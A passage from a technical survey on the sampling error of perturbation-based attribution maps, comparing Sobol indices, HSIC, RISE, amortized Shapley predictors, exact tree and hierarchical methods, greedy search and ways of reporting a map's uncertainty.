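Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the score when region $i$ joins a random selection of the other regions. For masks that keep or hide whole regions with $p=0.5$, the indices are

$$S_i=\frac{(\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i])^2}{4\,\mathrm{Var}(v)}\qquad\qquad S_{T_i}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i^2]}{4\,\mathrm{Var}(v)}$$

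The average change $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i]$ is the Banzhaf value, which debiased RISE already estimates. The first-order index therefore ranks regions by the size of that value and discards its sign. The total index adds information because it squares each change before averaging, so opposite changes can't cancel. In the photograph where either of two dogs is enough for a high score, each dog has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3. The gap between the two indices shows that the dogs' effects depend on each other.

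Squaring also exaggerates contrast. A's Banzhaf value is 2.3 times B's, but its total index is 4.3 times B's. Fel and colleagues observe that their maps are consistently sparser than RISE's, and squaring probably explains part of this.

### The Jansen estimator

Fel and colleagues use masks that dim each region by a random amount, from fully visible to fully black. They estimate the total index with a formula by the statistician Michiel Jansen:

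1. Draw $N$ random masks and query the model on each.
2. Draw a second set of $N$ masks.
3. For each region $i$, copy the first set, replace only the brightness of region $i$ with its brightness in the second set, and query the model on the copies.
4. Average the squared differences between the scores of the originals and those of the copies. Divide by twice the variance of the original scores.

If $M_n$ is an original mask and $M_n^{(i)}$ its copy with a new value for region $i$, the estimate is

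$$\hat S_{T_i}=\frac{1}{2N\,\hat V}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(v(M_n)-v\big(M_n^{(i)}\big)\Big)^2$$

Scoring both sets and all the copies takes $N(d+2)$ queries. Fel and colleagues used an 11 by 11 grid and $N=32$, which gives $32\times123=3{,}936$ queries. Only the first-order indices need the scores of the second set, so a map of total indices could skip 32 of these queries.

In *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) independently found Jansen's formula to be among the most accurate estimators, both for ranking inputs and for estimating the indices themselves. They randomly varied the test function, the number of model runs, the sampling method and other settings. The choice of estimator may matter little for images, though. According to *Sobol Attribution Method* in the documentation of Xplique, the explanation library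 that includes both methods, changing the estimator hardly affects the results.

Even 32 masks give each region 32 direct comparisons in which nothing else changes. If every region adds to the score in proportion to its brightness, then with ordinary random masks the standard deviation of an estimated total index is about 21% of the index's value. This excludes the error in $\hat V$, which rescales the whole map. A region that never affects the score gets exactly zero, as it does with random orderings. This advantage over RISE therefore comes from comparing masks that differ in one region and doesn't require a variance-based index.

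First-order estimates from the same queries are much noisier, because they compare masks that differ in every region except one. With 25 equally useful regions whose effects are purely additive, the first-order and total indices are identical, but at $N=32$ the standard deviation of a first-order estimate is about 1.7 times its value, even without counting the error common to all regions. Fel and colleagues found that maps of total indices did better on the deletion test than maps of first-order indices. They took this as evidence that joint effects matter, but the extra noise in the first-order maps could produce the same result.

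Noise also makes it harder to detect joint effects from the gap between a region's total and first-order indices. The total index can never be smaller than the first-order index, but *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) points out that common estimators can produce a smaller total index, which makes the estimated gap negative.

### Quasi-random masks

Independent random masks leave gaps and near-repeats by chance. Quasi-random sequences spread points more evenly over the space of possible masks. Fel and colleagues use a Sobol sequence, which is a separate invention of Ilya Sobol's from the indices. The documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, gives the start of the sequence in two dimensions. Used as masks for two regions, its first eight points would set these levels of brightness:

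| Mask | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First region | 0% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 37.5% | 87.5% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Second region | 0% | 50% | 25% | 75% | 37.5% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 62.5% |

Each region takes each of eight evenly spaced brightness levels exactly once. If we call a region dark when its brightness is below 50%, each of the four combinations of dark and bright occurs twice. Eight independent random masks would achieve this balance only 4% of the time. The balance is complete when the number of points is a power of two, and Xplique accepts only powers of two for $N$.

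For well-behaved functions and a fixed number of regions, the error of an average over such points eventually shrinks much faster than the usual $1/\sqrt{N}$. *Quasi-Monte Carlo with one categorical variable* (2025) gives $(\log N)^{d-1}/N$ as the rate at which the points become evenly spread. But with $d = 49$ regions and $N = 32$ masks, $(\log N)^{d-1}$ is about $10^{26}$, so the formula gives no useful bound at this size.

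Scrambling randomises the sequence but preserves its balance. *On dropping the first Sobol' point* (Owen, 2020) explains that scrambling also keeps the variance to at most a constant $\Gamma$ times that of ordinary random sampling. But the known upper bound on $\Gamma$ for Sobol points doubles with every added dimension and is at least $2^{48}$ for 49 regions.

Whether quasi-random masks help on a given image therefore has to be tested. They still balance each region separately, but no set of 32 masks can balance every pair among 49 regions. Each region has a pattern of dark and bright across the 32 masks, and at most 31 such patterns can be balanced and mutually uncorrelated.

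The start of the sequence also wastes some queries. The first point is all zeros and the second is all 0.5, in any number of dimensions. If both sets of masks in Jansen's design come from the start of one unscrambled sequence, replacing a region's value changes nothing in the first two masks, so 246 of the 3,936 queries give no information about any region. Scrambling the sequence would avoid this.

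An unscrambled sequence contains no random choices, so running the method twice gives the same map and doesn't reveal the sampling error. Measuring that error would take several sequences scrambled with different seeds.

### HSIC: comparing scores with a region kept and hidden

HSIC stands for Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a general measure of the dependence between two random quantities. The method of Novello and colleagues queries the model on $p$ masks that keep or hide each cell of a 7 by 7 grid with equal probability. (In their notation, $p$ is the number of masks.) For each region it then sorts the scores into two groups, according to whether the mask kept the region or hid it, and measures how different the two groups are. With their choice of kernel for the masks, the exact value is

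$$\mathrm{HSIC}_i=\frac{1}{8}\Big(\mathbb{E}[l(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[l(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[l(y,z)]\Big)$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are the scores of two independent masks that keep region $i$, and $z$ and $z'$ are the scores of two masks that hide it. The function $l$ measures the similarity of two scores, which is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, following a bell curve whose width is the median score. If the two groups of scores have the same distribution, the three terms cancel and the value is zero. In the three-region example, HSIC is 0.154 for A, 0.031 for B and 0.001 for C.

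HSIC can detect differences that an average misses. If the score is always 0.4 when a region is visible, but either 0 or 0.8 with equal probability when it is hidden, the averages are equal but HSIC is above zero. But when all the scores lie close together compared with the width of the bell curve, HSIC is nearly proportional to the squared difference between the two averages and gives the same ranking as the first-order Sobol index.

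Novello and colleagues choose the masks by Latin hypercube sampling. This divides the range of mask values for each region into $p$ equal intervals, uses each interval once, and combines the values of different regions at random. After the values are rounded to keep or hide, each region is visible in exactly half the masks if the number of masks is even. This removes the chance differences in how often each region is shown, which dominate the noise of original RISE, but two regions can still appear together more often than they should. According to Xplique's *Hsic Attribution Method* page, the library uses a Sobol sequence by default, so a default run does not follow the published procedure exactly.

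Novello and colleagues argue that HSIC needs only $p$ queries for an error of order $1/\sqrt{p}$, while Sobol indices need $p(d+2)$. As with the Shapley estimators compared earlier, using every query for every region reduces the number of queries, but the effects of all the other regions add noise to each region's estimate. The two methods' errors may therefore differ in size even when they are of the same order.

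In the earlier photograph, 25 of 49 cells contribute equally and additively to the score. With $N=32$, the Jansen estimate takes 1,632 queries and has an error of about 21%. HSIC would be almost pure noise with 32 queries, and would have an error of about 24% with 1,632. The two methods are therefore roughly equal here for the same number of queries, rather than a factor of 51 apart.

Estimating first-order Sobol indices doesn't require $p(d+2)$ queries either. *Efficiency of the averaged rank-based estimator for first order Sobol index inference* (Klein and Rochet, 2023) describes estimators that obtain them from a single ordinary sample by sorting it along each input. With on-off masks, it is enough to compare the average score when an input is on with the average score when it is off. Much of HSIC's theoretical reduction in queries therefore comes from leaving out the joint effects that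 a total index includes.

HSIC can miss inputs that matter, as an example by Novello and colleagues shows. The output is 1 if the first of three inputs is on and exactly one of the other two is on, and 0 otherwise. With 10,000 samples, HSIC was 0.018 for the first input and practically zero for the other two. The total Sobol index would be 2/3 for all three.

HSIC can recover the joint effect of two regions by treating the pair as one input and subtracting their individual values. Da Veiga (2021) proved in *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* that this subtraction isolates the joint effect for suitable kernels, and Novello and colleagues derived such a kernel for on-off masks. In a photograph of a puma, the left and right whiskers had a joint value of 9.2, while the highest value for any single region was 8.2. However, a 7 by 7 grid has 1,176 pairs, and the largest of so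 many estimates can be high by chance. Novello and colleagues also say they selected the photographs for this demonstration.

In another example, an object detector labelled a zebra as a cat. The HSIC map highlighted a real cat in the bottom right corner of the picture, but D-RISE did not, even with many samples and several grid sizes. Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the difference, though this is only one picture.

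### How quickly the maps settle

Fel and colleagues tested convergence on 500 ImageNet photographs with the classifier EfficientNet, using 7 by 7 masks for both Sobol and RISE. For each photograph and method, they treated a map made with 10,000 queries as the converged result and computed its rank correlation with maps made from fewer queries. Rank correlation compares only the order in which two maps rank the regions. The average correlation was 0.80 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE after 1,000 queries, and 0.97 for Sobol and 0.73 for RISE after 7,000.

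Novello and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 photographs, using final maps made from 13,000 queries, and HSIC converged faster than both other methods. They call these final maps "asymptotical", in quotation marks, because 13,000 queries are still a finite sample.

Both tests compare each method's maps with its own final map. A procedure that produced the same map for every input would reach a correlation of 1 after the first query. High agreement therefore doesn't show that a map has reached its target quantity or that the target is useful.

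The final maps also contain sampling error, which limits how high the correlation can go. If the errors of two maps are independent, their correlation is roughly the product of each map's correlation with the exact map. RISE's 0.73 could then mean that the map from 7,000 masks correlates at 0.83 with the exact map and the one from 10,000 at 0.88. But at the usual $1/N$ rate, the correlation after 1,000 masks should have been only about 0.43. Fel and colleagues measured 0.65, so this kind of random error does not account for the whole curve.

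The use of ranks may explain its flatness. Without sampling noise, all regions that have no effect would have the same RISE value, so chance alone determines their order in each map. If they make up a share $f$ of the image and rank below all the others, the rank correlation between two independent maps levels off near $1-f^3$, even with millions of masks. For $f=0.65$ this limit is 0.73. By then the remaining noise could be too small to see on a heat map. Sobol gives those regions exactly zero, so they tie in both maps and don't lower the correlation.

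Sobol may also have had an advantage from shared masks. Fel and colleagues describe their sequence as deterministic, and a longer run of such a sequence begins with the same points as a shorter one. If they did not scramble it, about 70% of the masks behind the final map were also used for the 7,000-query map. If errors average out like random ones, two maps of pure noise with that overlap would have a correlation of about 0.84. RISE's 0.73 is lower, so its final maps almost certainly came from separate draws. After 1,000 queries, shared masks would give pure noise a correlation of only about 0.32, so Sobol's 0.80 at that point is the better evidence that its maps settle quickly.

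Fel (2024), in his doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, credits quasi-random sequences with halving the computing time. In the original comparison, Sobol took 6.4 seconds per image and RISE took 13.2, mainly because Sobol used 3,936 queries and RISE used 8,000. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the sequences, because Sobol also used a different statistic, paired masks that differ in one region, and partial dimming.

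Both papers compared their methods with the original RISE formula, which does not centre the scores. HSIC subtracts averages, and the Sobol estimate takes differences between scores. In the earlier additive example on a 7 by 7 grid, centring alone cut the number of masks RISE needed by a factor of 26. That example was a best case, but the saving is larger than either paper reports. Separating the causes of the reported savings would require running centred RISE on the same balanced masks and comparing maps from independently scrambled draws.

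### Losing the sign and size of an effect

Squared changes and exact HSIC values can't be negative, so maps made from them don't show whether an area raises or lowers the class score. If hiding a cat makes a classifier more confident that a photograph shows a dog, the cat can have some of the highest values in the "dog" map, whereas RISE would give it some of the lowest.

Fel and colleagues offer a signed variant to address this. It hides each region once in the otherwise complete image and gives the total index a plus sign if the score falls and a minus sign if it rises. This takes 121 extra queries on an 11 by 11 grid, plus one for the complete image. It also brings back the weakness of occlusion. Hiding only one of the two dogs doesn't change the score, so the sign function returns 0 and both dogs disappear from the signed map despite their high total indices. In a real network, the score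 would change slightly, and that tiny change would decide the sign.

They expected the sign to help in photographs with several kinds of object. In the pointing game on Pascal VOC, a set of such photographs, the signed variant raised the hit rate from 87.7% to 89.8% with VGG16 but lowered it from 89.6% to 86.7% with ResNet50.

Sobol indices also don't show the size of an effect, because they are shares of the total variance. Suppose a class probability varies only between 0.0010 and 0.0012 under all masks. A region responsible for most of this variation would get an index close to 1, just like a region that moves the probability from 0 to 0.9. Printing the variance beside the map would show the difference and require no extra queries.

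The indices also depend on how much of the input the masks hide. When Fel and colleagues explained film-review classifications, masks that removed half the words often removed those that supported the prediction, and occlusion did better on their word-removal test. Removing only about 5% of the words made the two methods' results comparable. Changing this fraction also changes the quantity the index estimates, as changing the keep probability does for RISE.

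### Later uses

In Fel and colleagues' tests of Sobol maps, benchmark scores stopped improving after about 2,500 queries, but the map's rank correlation with the final map kept rising up to 7,000. Xplique recommends setting $N$ to 16, 32 or 64 for these maps and states that "more is useless", which may be true of the benchmark scores but isn't true of the map.

Both methods have uses beyond heat maps of single photographs. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) uses them to estimate how much a network relies on learned concepts, again with $N=32$ and Jansen's formula for Sobol. *Less is More* (2024) uses HSIC attribution as its main baseline and reports better deletion and insertion scores, but these scores compare map quality and don't test convergence. No one seems to have published an independent replication of the convergence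 tests.

Interpreto, a library for explaining language models, can compute Sobol indices for words and tokens. Its example code computes first-order indices with eight perturbations per token. If that number is $N$ and the library uses the first-order estimator described above, then for a text with ten equally influential words and additive effects, each word's estimated index would have a standard deviation more than four times the index's true value.

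## Avoiding random sampling when the map is made

Someone who requests an explanation of the same prediction twice, such as a patient disputing a diagnosis, can reasonably expect the same map both times. Methods that draw random masks produce the same map only if the user fixes the seed. Fixing the seed takes no extra computation, but it doesn't reduce the sampling error, so every run repeats the same error.

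A better solution would also remove the error. Some researchers move the random sampling into the training of a second network, which then predicts each map in a single run. Others compute exact values, or search for the most important regions instead of averaging over random masks. These methods have their own errors, and running a method again usually doesn't reveal them.

### Training a network to predict the map

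Kernel SHAP starts from nothing with every image, even after a thousand similar ones. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, instead train a second network, the predictor, which takes an input and outputs a Shapley value for every region. Exact Shapley values would be too expensive to use as training examples, so FastSHAP trains on the model's scores directly:

1. Pick a training input $x$ and draw a random mask $S$ according to Kernel SHAP's weights.
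2. Run the predictor to get a value $g_i(x)$ for each region.
3. Add up the values of the visible regions and compare the sum with the difference between the masked input's score and the empty input's score.
4. Adjust the predictor's weights to reduce the squared difference, and repeat with other inputs and masks.

The training therefore minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(v_x(S)-v_x(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}g_i(x)\Big)^2\Big]$$

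FastSHAP uses Kernel SHAP's regression but trains one shared network instead of fitting separate coefficients for each input. Jethani and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the best possible predictor outputs exact Shapley values if its values always add up to the correct total.

The tests of FastSHAP used tabular data, including census records with 12 features and company accounts with 96. Kernel SHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model runs per prediction to match FastSHAP's accuracy. This is a large saving, but Kernel SHAP is more accurate when given more runs than that, because its error keeps shrinking while FastSHAP's does not. For the census records, trying all 4,096 masks would give the exact answer.

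In 2022, Ian Covert, Chanwoo Kim and Su-In Lee introduced ViT Shapley, which applies the same training to vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches.

### Learning from noisy maps

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, use a simpler procedure. They make a cheap, noisy map for each training image and train the predictor to reproduce it. To see why this works, take one region of one image. Let $\phi$ be its exact value, $\hat\phi$ an unbiased estimate from random masks, and $g$ the prediction. Then

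$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g-\hat\phi)^2\big]=(g-\phi)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi)$$

The variance does not depend on $g$, so the network can reduce its average squared error only by moving its prediction closer to the exact value. In the three-region example, one random ordering gives A a value of 0.4 half the time, 0.6 a sixth of the time and 0.7 a third of the time. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of these, 0.533, which is A's exact Shapley value. The errors must be squared for this to work, because any prediction from 0.4 to 0.6 would minimize the average absolute error.

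In practice each training image has only one noisy map, so the noise averages out over similar images instead of over repeated estimates for the same image. This fails if the network memorises the noise in each map. To guard against this, Covert and colleagues kept the version of the network that best predicted independent noisy maps for a separate set of photographs.

Training on more images does not remove bias. If the estimates are too high by $b$ on average, the network learns $\phi+b$. An estimator that is good for a single map can therefore be a poor choice for training. Covert and colleagues demonstrated this with SGD-Shapley, which is biased but often had the lowest squared error of the three estimators they compared. When they trained a network on its maps, the network's predictions were worse than the maps themselves.

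### What the training costs and saves

Covert and colleagues tested the method on a vision transformer, with photographs from ten ImageNet classes divided into 14 by 14 patches. They trained on 9,469 photographs and made the noisiest set of maps with 512 masks per map. For comparison, they ran Kernel SHAP with a million masks on 100 photographs to get nearly exact values. The predictor trained on the noisiest maps had about the same squared error as Kernel SHAP with 20,000 masks, roughly 40 times the number used for each training map.

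Training for 50 passes through the photographs took about four hours on one graphics card. This was as much computation as 183 queries per photograph, less than making the noisy maps took. Including the validation photographs, the whole preparation took about as much computation as 7.6 million queries, which Kernel SHAP with 20,000 masks would use on 380 photographs. The preparation is therefore worthwhile for someone who needs thousands of maps, but not ten.

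In one comparison, the predictor had lower error than Kernel SHAP even when trained on only 250 photographs. Both used the same amount of computation per photograph, which was 2,440 masks for Kernel SHAP and 2,257 masks plus training for the predictor. ViT Shapley's training procedure gave similar accuracy for the same total computation and was slightly more accurate at the largest budget.

The results were worse for Banzhaf values, which have the same pattern as RISE values at $p=0.5$. Most photographs had very small Banzhaf values and a few had large ones, which dominated the squared error, so the network could keep this error low by predicting roughly zero for most photographs. Its maps had a lower squared error than the noisy maps but ranked the patches less accurately. Rescaling every training map to the same overall size improved the rankings but introduced a bias and raised the squared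 error. LIME had the same problem, and a predictor for RISE maps probably would too.

### Errors on unfamiliar images

The predictor also did well on photographs it had not seen in training, but these came from the same ten classes. A scan from another hospital's machine might differ much more from the training images, and the predictor's error could be far larger. Running the predictor again would return the same map, so repeated runs would not reveal the error. More queries to the original model could help only if someone used them to retrain the predictor. Retraining with a new seed would also change the maps.

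One reply is that a few fresh queries can correct the prediction. Jethani and colleagues offer a simple version, which queries only the full and the empty input. It compares the difference between their scores with the sum of the predicted values, and spreads the gap evenly over the regions:

$$g_i^{\text{corrected}}=g_i+\frac{1}{d}\Big(v(\text{full})-v(\varnothing)-\sum_j g_j\Big)$$

They prove that this correction never increases the total squared error. Suppose the predictor gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three-region example. These values sum to 0.9 instead of 0.8, so the correction subtracts 0.033 from each. The total squared error falls from 0.0100 to 0.0067, although A's value moves further from the exact 0.533. Because every region changes by the same amount, the rescaled heat map looks the same, as with debiased RISE, and a map that highlights the wrong object will still highlight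 it after the correction.

Correcting the pattern requires masks that hide some regions and keep others. If the prediction and a fresh unbiased estimate have independent errors with squared sizes $P$ and $V$, the best weighted average of the two has a squared error of

$$\frac{PV}{P+V}$$

For a predictor as accurate as Kernel SHAP with 20,000 masks, 512 fresh masks would reduce the squared error by only 2.5%. Halving the squared error would take 20,000 fresh masks. Using the predicted map as a surrogate in Kernel SHAP would not help, because the map contains no joint effects, unlike the decision trees used earlier.

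Fresh queries are more useful for detecting bad predictions. If the prediction differs from a 512-mask estimate by much more than that estimate's sampling error, the predictor is probably unreliable for that image. The user can then discard the prediction and use ordinary random sampling.

### Exact values for decision trees

Some models have a structure that makes exact Shapley values fast to compute. The clearest example is a decision tree, in which an input follows branches until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Scott Lundberg and colleagues, uses the fact that each leaf depends only on the few features tested on the way to it.

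A tree with five leaves can reproduce the scores of the three-region example. Each leaf requires certain regions to be visible and others to be hidden. When regions appear in random order, a region that must be visible gets credit for the leaf's score if it completes the visible set before any region that must stay hidden appears. A region that must stay hidden loses the score if it is the first to break a complete set. For a leaf with score $w$ that needs $a$ regions visible and $b$ hidden, the average credits are

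$$+\,w\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\quad\text{and}\quad-\,w\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

The tree's output is the sum over its leaves, so the credits also add up:

| Leaf | Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden, B visible | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A visible, B hidden | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| A and B visible, C hidden | 0.7 | 0.117 | 0.117 | −0.233 |
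| A, B and C visible | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| Total | | 0.533 | 0.233 | 0.033 |

These are the exact Shapley values, computed without random masks. For a fixed baseline, a model with 1,000 trees of 32 leaves each needs 32,000 such calculations, whether it has 20 features or 2,000.

Exact values still depend on how hidden features are filled in, as they do on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between filling them in independently of the visible features and filling them in with values that are plausible given the visible ones. These two rules are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent. Suppose a model outputs its first feature, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second feature is always a copy of the first. When both are 1, the first rule gives them Shapley values of 0.5 and 0, and the second gives 0.25 each.

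### Restricting which regions can be visible together

Unlike a decision tree, an image network has no small set of leaves to sum over, but exact calculation becomes feasible if a method rules out most masks. One way is to divide an 8 by 8 grid into halves, then quarters, and so on down to single cells. At each division, at least one of the two parts must be entirely visible or entirely hidden. This leaves 2,732 of the $2^{64}$ possible masks, which is fewer queries than a typical RISE map uses.

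The result is an Owen value, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen. It averages only over orderings that reveal one part completely before starting on the other. The SHAP software library uses this approach for images. Restricting the orderings changes the quantity being computed, and the values depend on how the regions are grouped. In the three-region example, grouping A with B gives A, B and C values of 0.525, 0.225 and 0.05, while grouping B with C gives 0.55, 0.225 and 0.025. C's value is twice as large under the first grouping, and the difference is not due to sampling error.

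h-SHAP, by Jacopo Teneggi, Alexandre Luster and Jeremias Sulam, goes further. It computes exact Shapley values for the four quarters of an image with 16 masks, then divides only the quarters that pass a threshold and hides everything else. This gives the correct Shapley values if any one important region is enough for a high score, as when a scan counts as positive because it shows at least one lesion. It would therefore find both dogs in the two-dog photograph. But if "bicycle" requires both a wheel and a handlebar, and these lie in different quarters, every query in the second round hides one of them. The scores are all zero, and the search ends without finding either.

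### Searching for the most important regions

In 2019, Ruth Fong, Mandela Patrick and Andrea Vedaldi proposed extremal perturbations, which replace the average over masks with a search for the best one. The method fixes the share of the image that may stay visible, say 10%, and gradually adjusts a smooth mask of that size to maximise the class score. It needs the model's gradients, so it doesn't work on a black box. The search can also stop at a mask that no small change improves, even though a very different mask would score higher. In the two-dog photograph, the smallest sufficient mask shows only one dog, and which dog it shows may depend on where the search starts.

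Greedy search needs only the model's scores. It starts with everything hidden, tries revealing each region, keeps the one that gives the highest score, and repeats this with the remaining regions. *Less is More* (2024) used it to rank image regions. In the three-region example, it picks A, then B, then C. For 64 regions, it tests 2,080 sets. It has no sampling error, but each choice depends on the earlier ones. After it picks one dog, the other adds nothing and may rank below the lawn. The ranking also doesn't measure average contribution, because a region that contributes a lot on average can rank low if an earlier choice makes it redundant.

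*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy search with sampling methods on ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet50. On correctly classified photographs, greedy search had an insertion score of 0.84, while RISE and HSIC had 0.62. It also had a better deletion score, 0.13 against 0.25 for RISE and 0.23 for HSIC. However, some of its lead comes from optimising for the test, because greedy search chooses regions by how well a partly visible image scores, which the insertion test also measures. Greedy search used about 4,080 queries per photograph, roughly twice the number of sets, probably because it also queried the complement of each set.

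They then tested whether a better starting set would improve the search. CoPAIR combines the regions into larger groups and tests single groups and pairs of groups. TRACE searches for the best set of a fixed size, usually eight regions for classifiers:

1. Draw 32 random sets of eight regions and query the model on each.
2. Keep the seven sets with the highest scores.
3. Make the regions that occur often in those seven more likely in the next draw.
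4. After five rounds, order the regions of the best set greedily, keep as many as needed for 80% of its score, and let greedy search rank the rest.

On 100 photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14, a network trained on images with captions, had classified correctly, the starting set made a clear difference:

| Start of the greedy search | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Queries |
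|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 0.839 | 0.108 | 4,112 |
| Random regions, three seeds | 0.825 to 0.827 | 0.129 to 0.143 | 3,691 to 3,742 |
| CoPAIR | 0.865 | 0.125 | 3,653 |
| TRACE | 0.872 | 0.120 | 3,733 |

Plain greedy search had the best deletion score, so a start that improved the insertion score worsened the deletion score. The three random starts had nearly equal insertion scores, but these are averages over 100 photographs and don't show whether the starts produced similar rankings for any one photograph.

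TRACE also brings back random sampling. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose eight regions out of 64, and TRACE tries at most 160. Gu and colleagues assume that 0.5% of all sets score at least 80% as high as the best one, and that each round raises the odds of drawing such a set by half. Under those assumptions, they estimate that TRACE would find one in 88% of runs. They say the variation between runs is small, but their experiments used a single fixed seed.

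The chosen regions also changed with the size of the set. On average, only 43% of the top four regions from a search for eight were also chosen in a search for four, compared with 6% expected by chance. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of random sampling. Doing so would require repeating the search for the same size with several seeds.

Gu and colleagues also used TRACE to correct models' wrong answers about whether a particular object was present in a photograph. They searched for a set of regions that, shown alone, led the model to the right answer. With about 165 queries per case, this worked for 255 of 270 wrong answers by Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 by LLaVA-v1.5-7B. If a model wrongly answers "yes", hiding most of the photograph may be enough to change the answer to "no", whichever regions stay visible. For these corrections, they report no comparison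 with random sets of the same size, so the results don't show how much the choice of regions mattered.

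## Reporting the uncertainty of a map

A better estimator reduces sampling error, but for a neural network and 49 regions, no practical number of random masks removes it. Another approach is to accept the remaining noise and report its size. On this view, a map should come with a margin of error, as an opinion poll does, and regions whose values are too close to tell apart should not be ranked.

*RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten et al., 2021) argues that people who see an explanation without its uncertainty may trust it too much. It cites a survey in which clinicians said that explanations alone would not make a model trustworthy and that the model's uncertainty also mattered.

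### Choosing the number of masks from an error target

RELAX adapts RISE to encoders, networks that turn a photograph into a list of numbers (a representation) instead of class probabilities. It scores each mask by the cosine similarity between the representations of the masked and complete photographs, which here lies between 0 and 1. A pixel's value is the score multiplied by the mask's value at that pixel, averaged over the masks. This is RISE's formula without the division by the keep probability $p$.

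To decide how many masks this average needs, RELAX uses a bound of the kind known as Hoeffding's inequality. It limits how often an average of independent terms can be far from its target, and requires only the range of the terms. If every term lies between $a$ and $b$, the error is below $t$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ as long as

$$N\ge\frac{(b-a)^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

In RELAX, $b-a$ is 1. Wickstrøm and colleagues used 3,000 masks and state that this keeps the error below 0.01 with 99% probability. Their formula requires about 26,500 masks for that. With 3,000, it guarantees only that the error is below 0.030 with the same probability.

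The stated error may still be nearly right. The bound has to hold for any scores in the range, including scores that jump between 0 and 1, but real similarities vary much less. If the similarities average about 0.67 and the blended masks have a variance of 0.11, as in RISE, about 99% of errors should be smaller than 0.011. Measurements on ten photographs also gave errors far below the bound.

Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024), in *REPEAT*, tried to tighten the bound by using the range of scores that actually occurs. With 1,000 masks on each of 1,000 photographs, the similarities ran from 0.5 to 0.84. Their version multiplies the number of masks by the width of this range:

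$$N\ge(b-a)\,\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

For an error of at most 0.035 with 95% probability, the case they use, RELAX's bound gives $\ln(2/0.05)/(2 \times 0.035^2) = 3.69/0.00245$, or 1,506 masks. Multiplying this by the observed width of 0.34 gives 512, but they report 1,258.

The smaller number of masks would not be safe, because the average is taken over products of a similarity and a mask value, which are 0 whenever the mask hides the pixel. The products therefore range from 0 to 0.84. With this width, REPEAT's formula gives 1,265 masks, close to the number it reports, and Hoeffding's inequality, which squares the width, gives 1,063. The saving over RELAX is then about 30% instead of two thirds. REPEAT then relaxes the error target to 0.04 and uses about 1,000 masks, which is enough, since Hoeffding's inequality requires 813. But the observed range comes from a single encoder, and another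 could produce similarities outside it.

For RISE values, the bound is even looser. With scores between 0 and 1 and $p=0.5$, each term can be as large as 2. The region used in earlier sections has a target value of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2 among the scores. To keep its error below 0.015 with a probability of 95%, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 32,800 masks. Calculating from the variance gives about 4,100, or 1,400 if the method subtracts the average score first. The bound is useful before the first query, when nothing is known about the scores, but after a few hundred queries their measured spread gives a much better estimate of the number of masks needed.

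### Margins from the queries already made

The queries used to compute a map are also enough to estimate its error. The standard deviation of a RISE value can be estimated from the measured spread of the $N$ terms it averages. When $N$ is large, the errors are close to normally distributed (the central limit theorem), so the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations contains the target in about 95% of runs. In the worked case with 4,000 masks, this interval is 0.4 ± 0.015.

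The approximation fails when a few rare masks determine the result. Suppose the model recognises an object only if all of it is visible, and one mask in a thousand shows all of it. A sample of 1,000 masks then has a 37% chance of containing no such mask. In that case, all the scores would be low and similar, and the interval would be narrow but wrong.

Regression estimates have no equally simple formula for their sampling error, but the bootstrap, which SLICE uses to find unreliable superpixels, works for them too. It resamples the queries a few hundred times, computes a map from each resample, and uses the spread of the maps to estimate the error. If the original masks came in complementary pairs, the bootstrap has to resample whole pairs, because the two scores in a pair are not independent.

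The ordinary bootstrap also assumes that the original masks were independent draws, so it goes wrong when a method never queries the same mask twice. In the extreme case, the sample contains every possible mask and the map is exact, but the bootstrap still reports an error. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, proposes a "symmetric bootstrap" for Kernel SHAP that avoids this. It works separately on each group of masks that keep the same number of features. If the sample contains $n$ of the $M$ masks in a group, each resample uses them as follows:

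- A share $n/M$ of the sampled masks appears once.
- Half of the rest appear twice.
- The other half do not appear.

If 20 of 40 possible masks are used, each resample includes ten of them once and five twice, and leaves out the other five. If all 40 are used, each resample includes every mask exactly once, so the estimated error is zero, as it should be.

Aanes tested the symmetric bootstrap on predictions of life expectancy by comparing its estimates with the real spread over 300 runs. With 16 features and 400 masks, its estimates closely matched the real spread, while the bootstrap built into shapr, an R package for Shapley values, underestimated the spread for most features. With five features and 14 masks, the symmetric bootstrap's estimates were sometimes slightly too low and shapr's slightly too high. Both tests used linear models and the same dataset, so they don't show how well either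 bootstrap works for a neural network.

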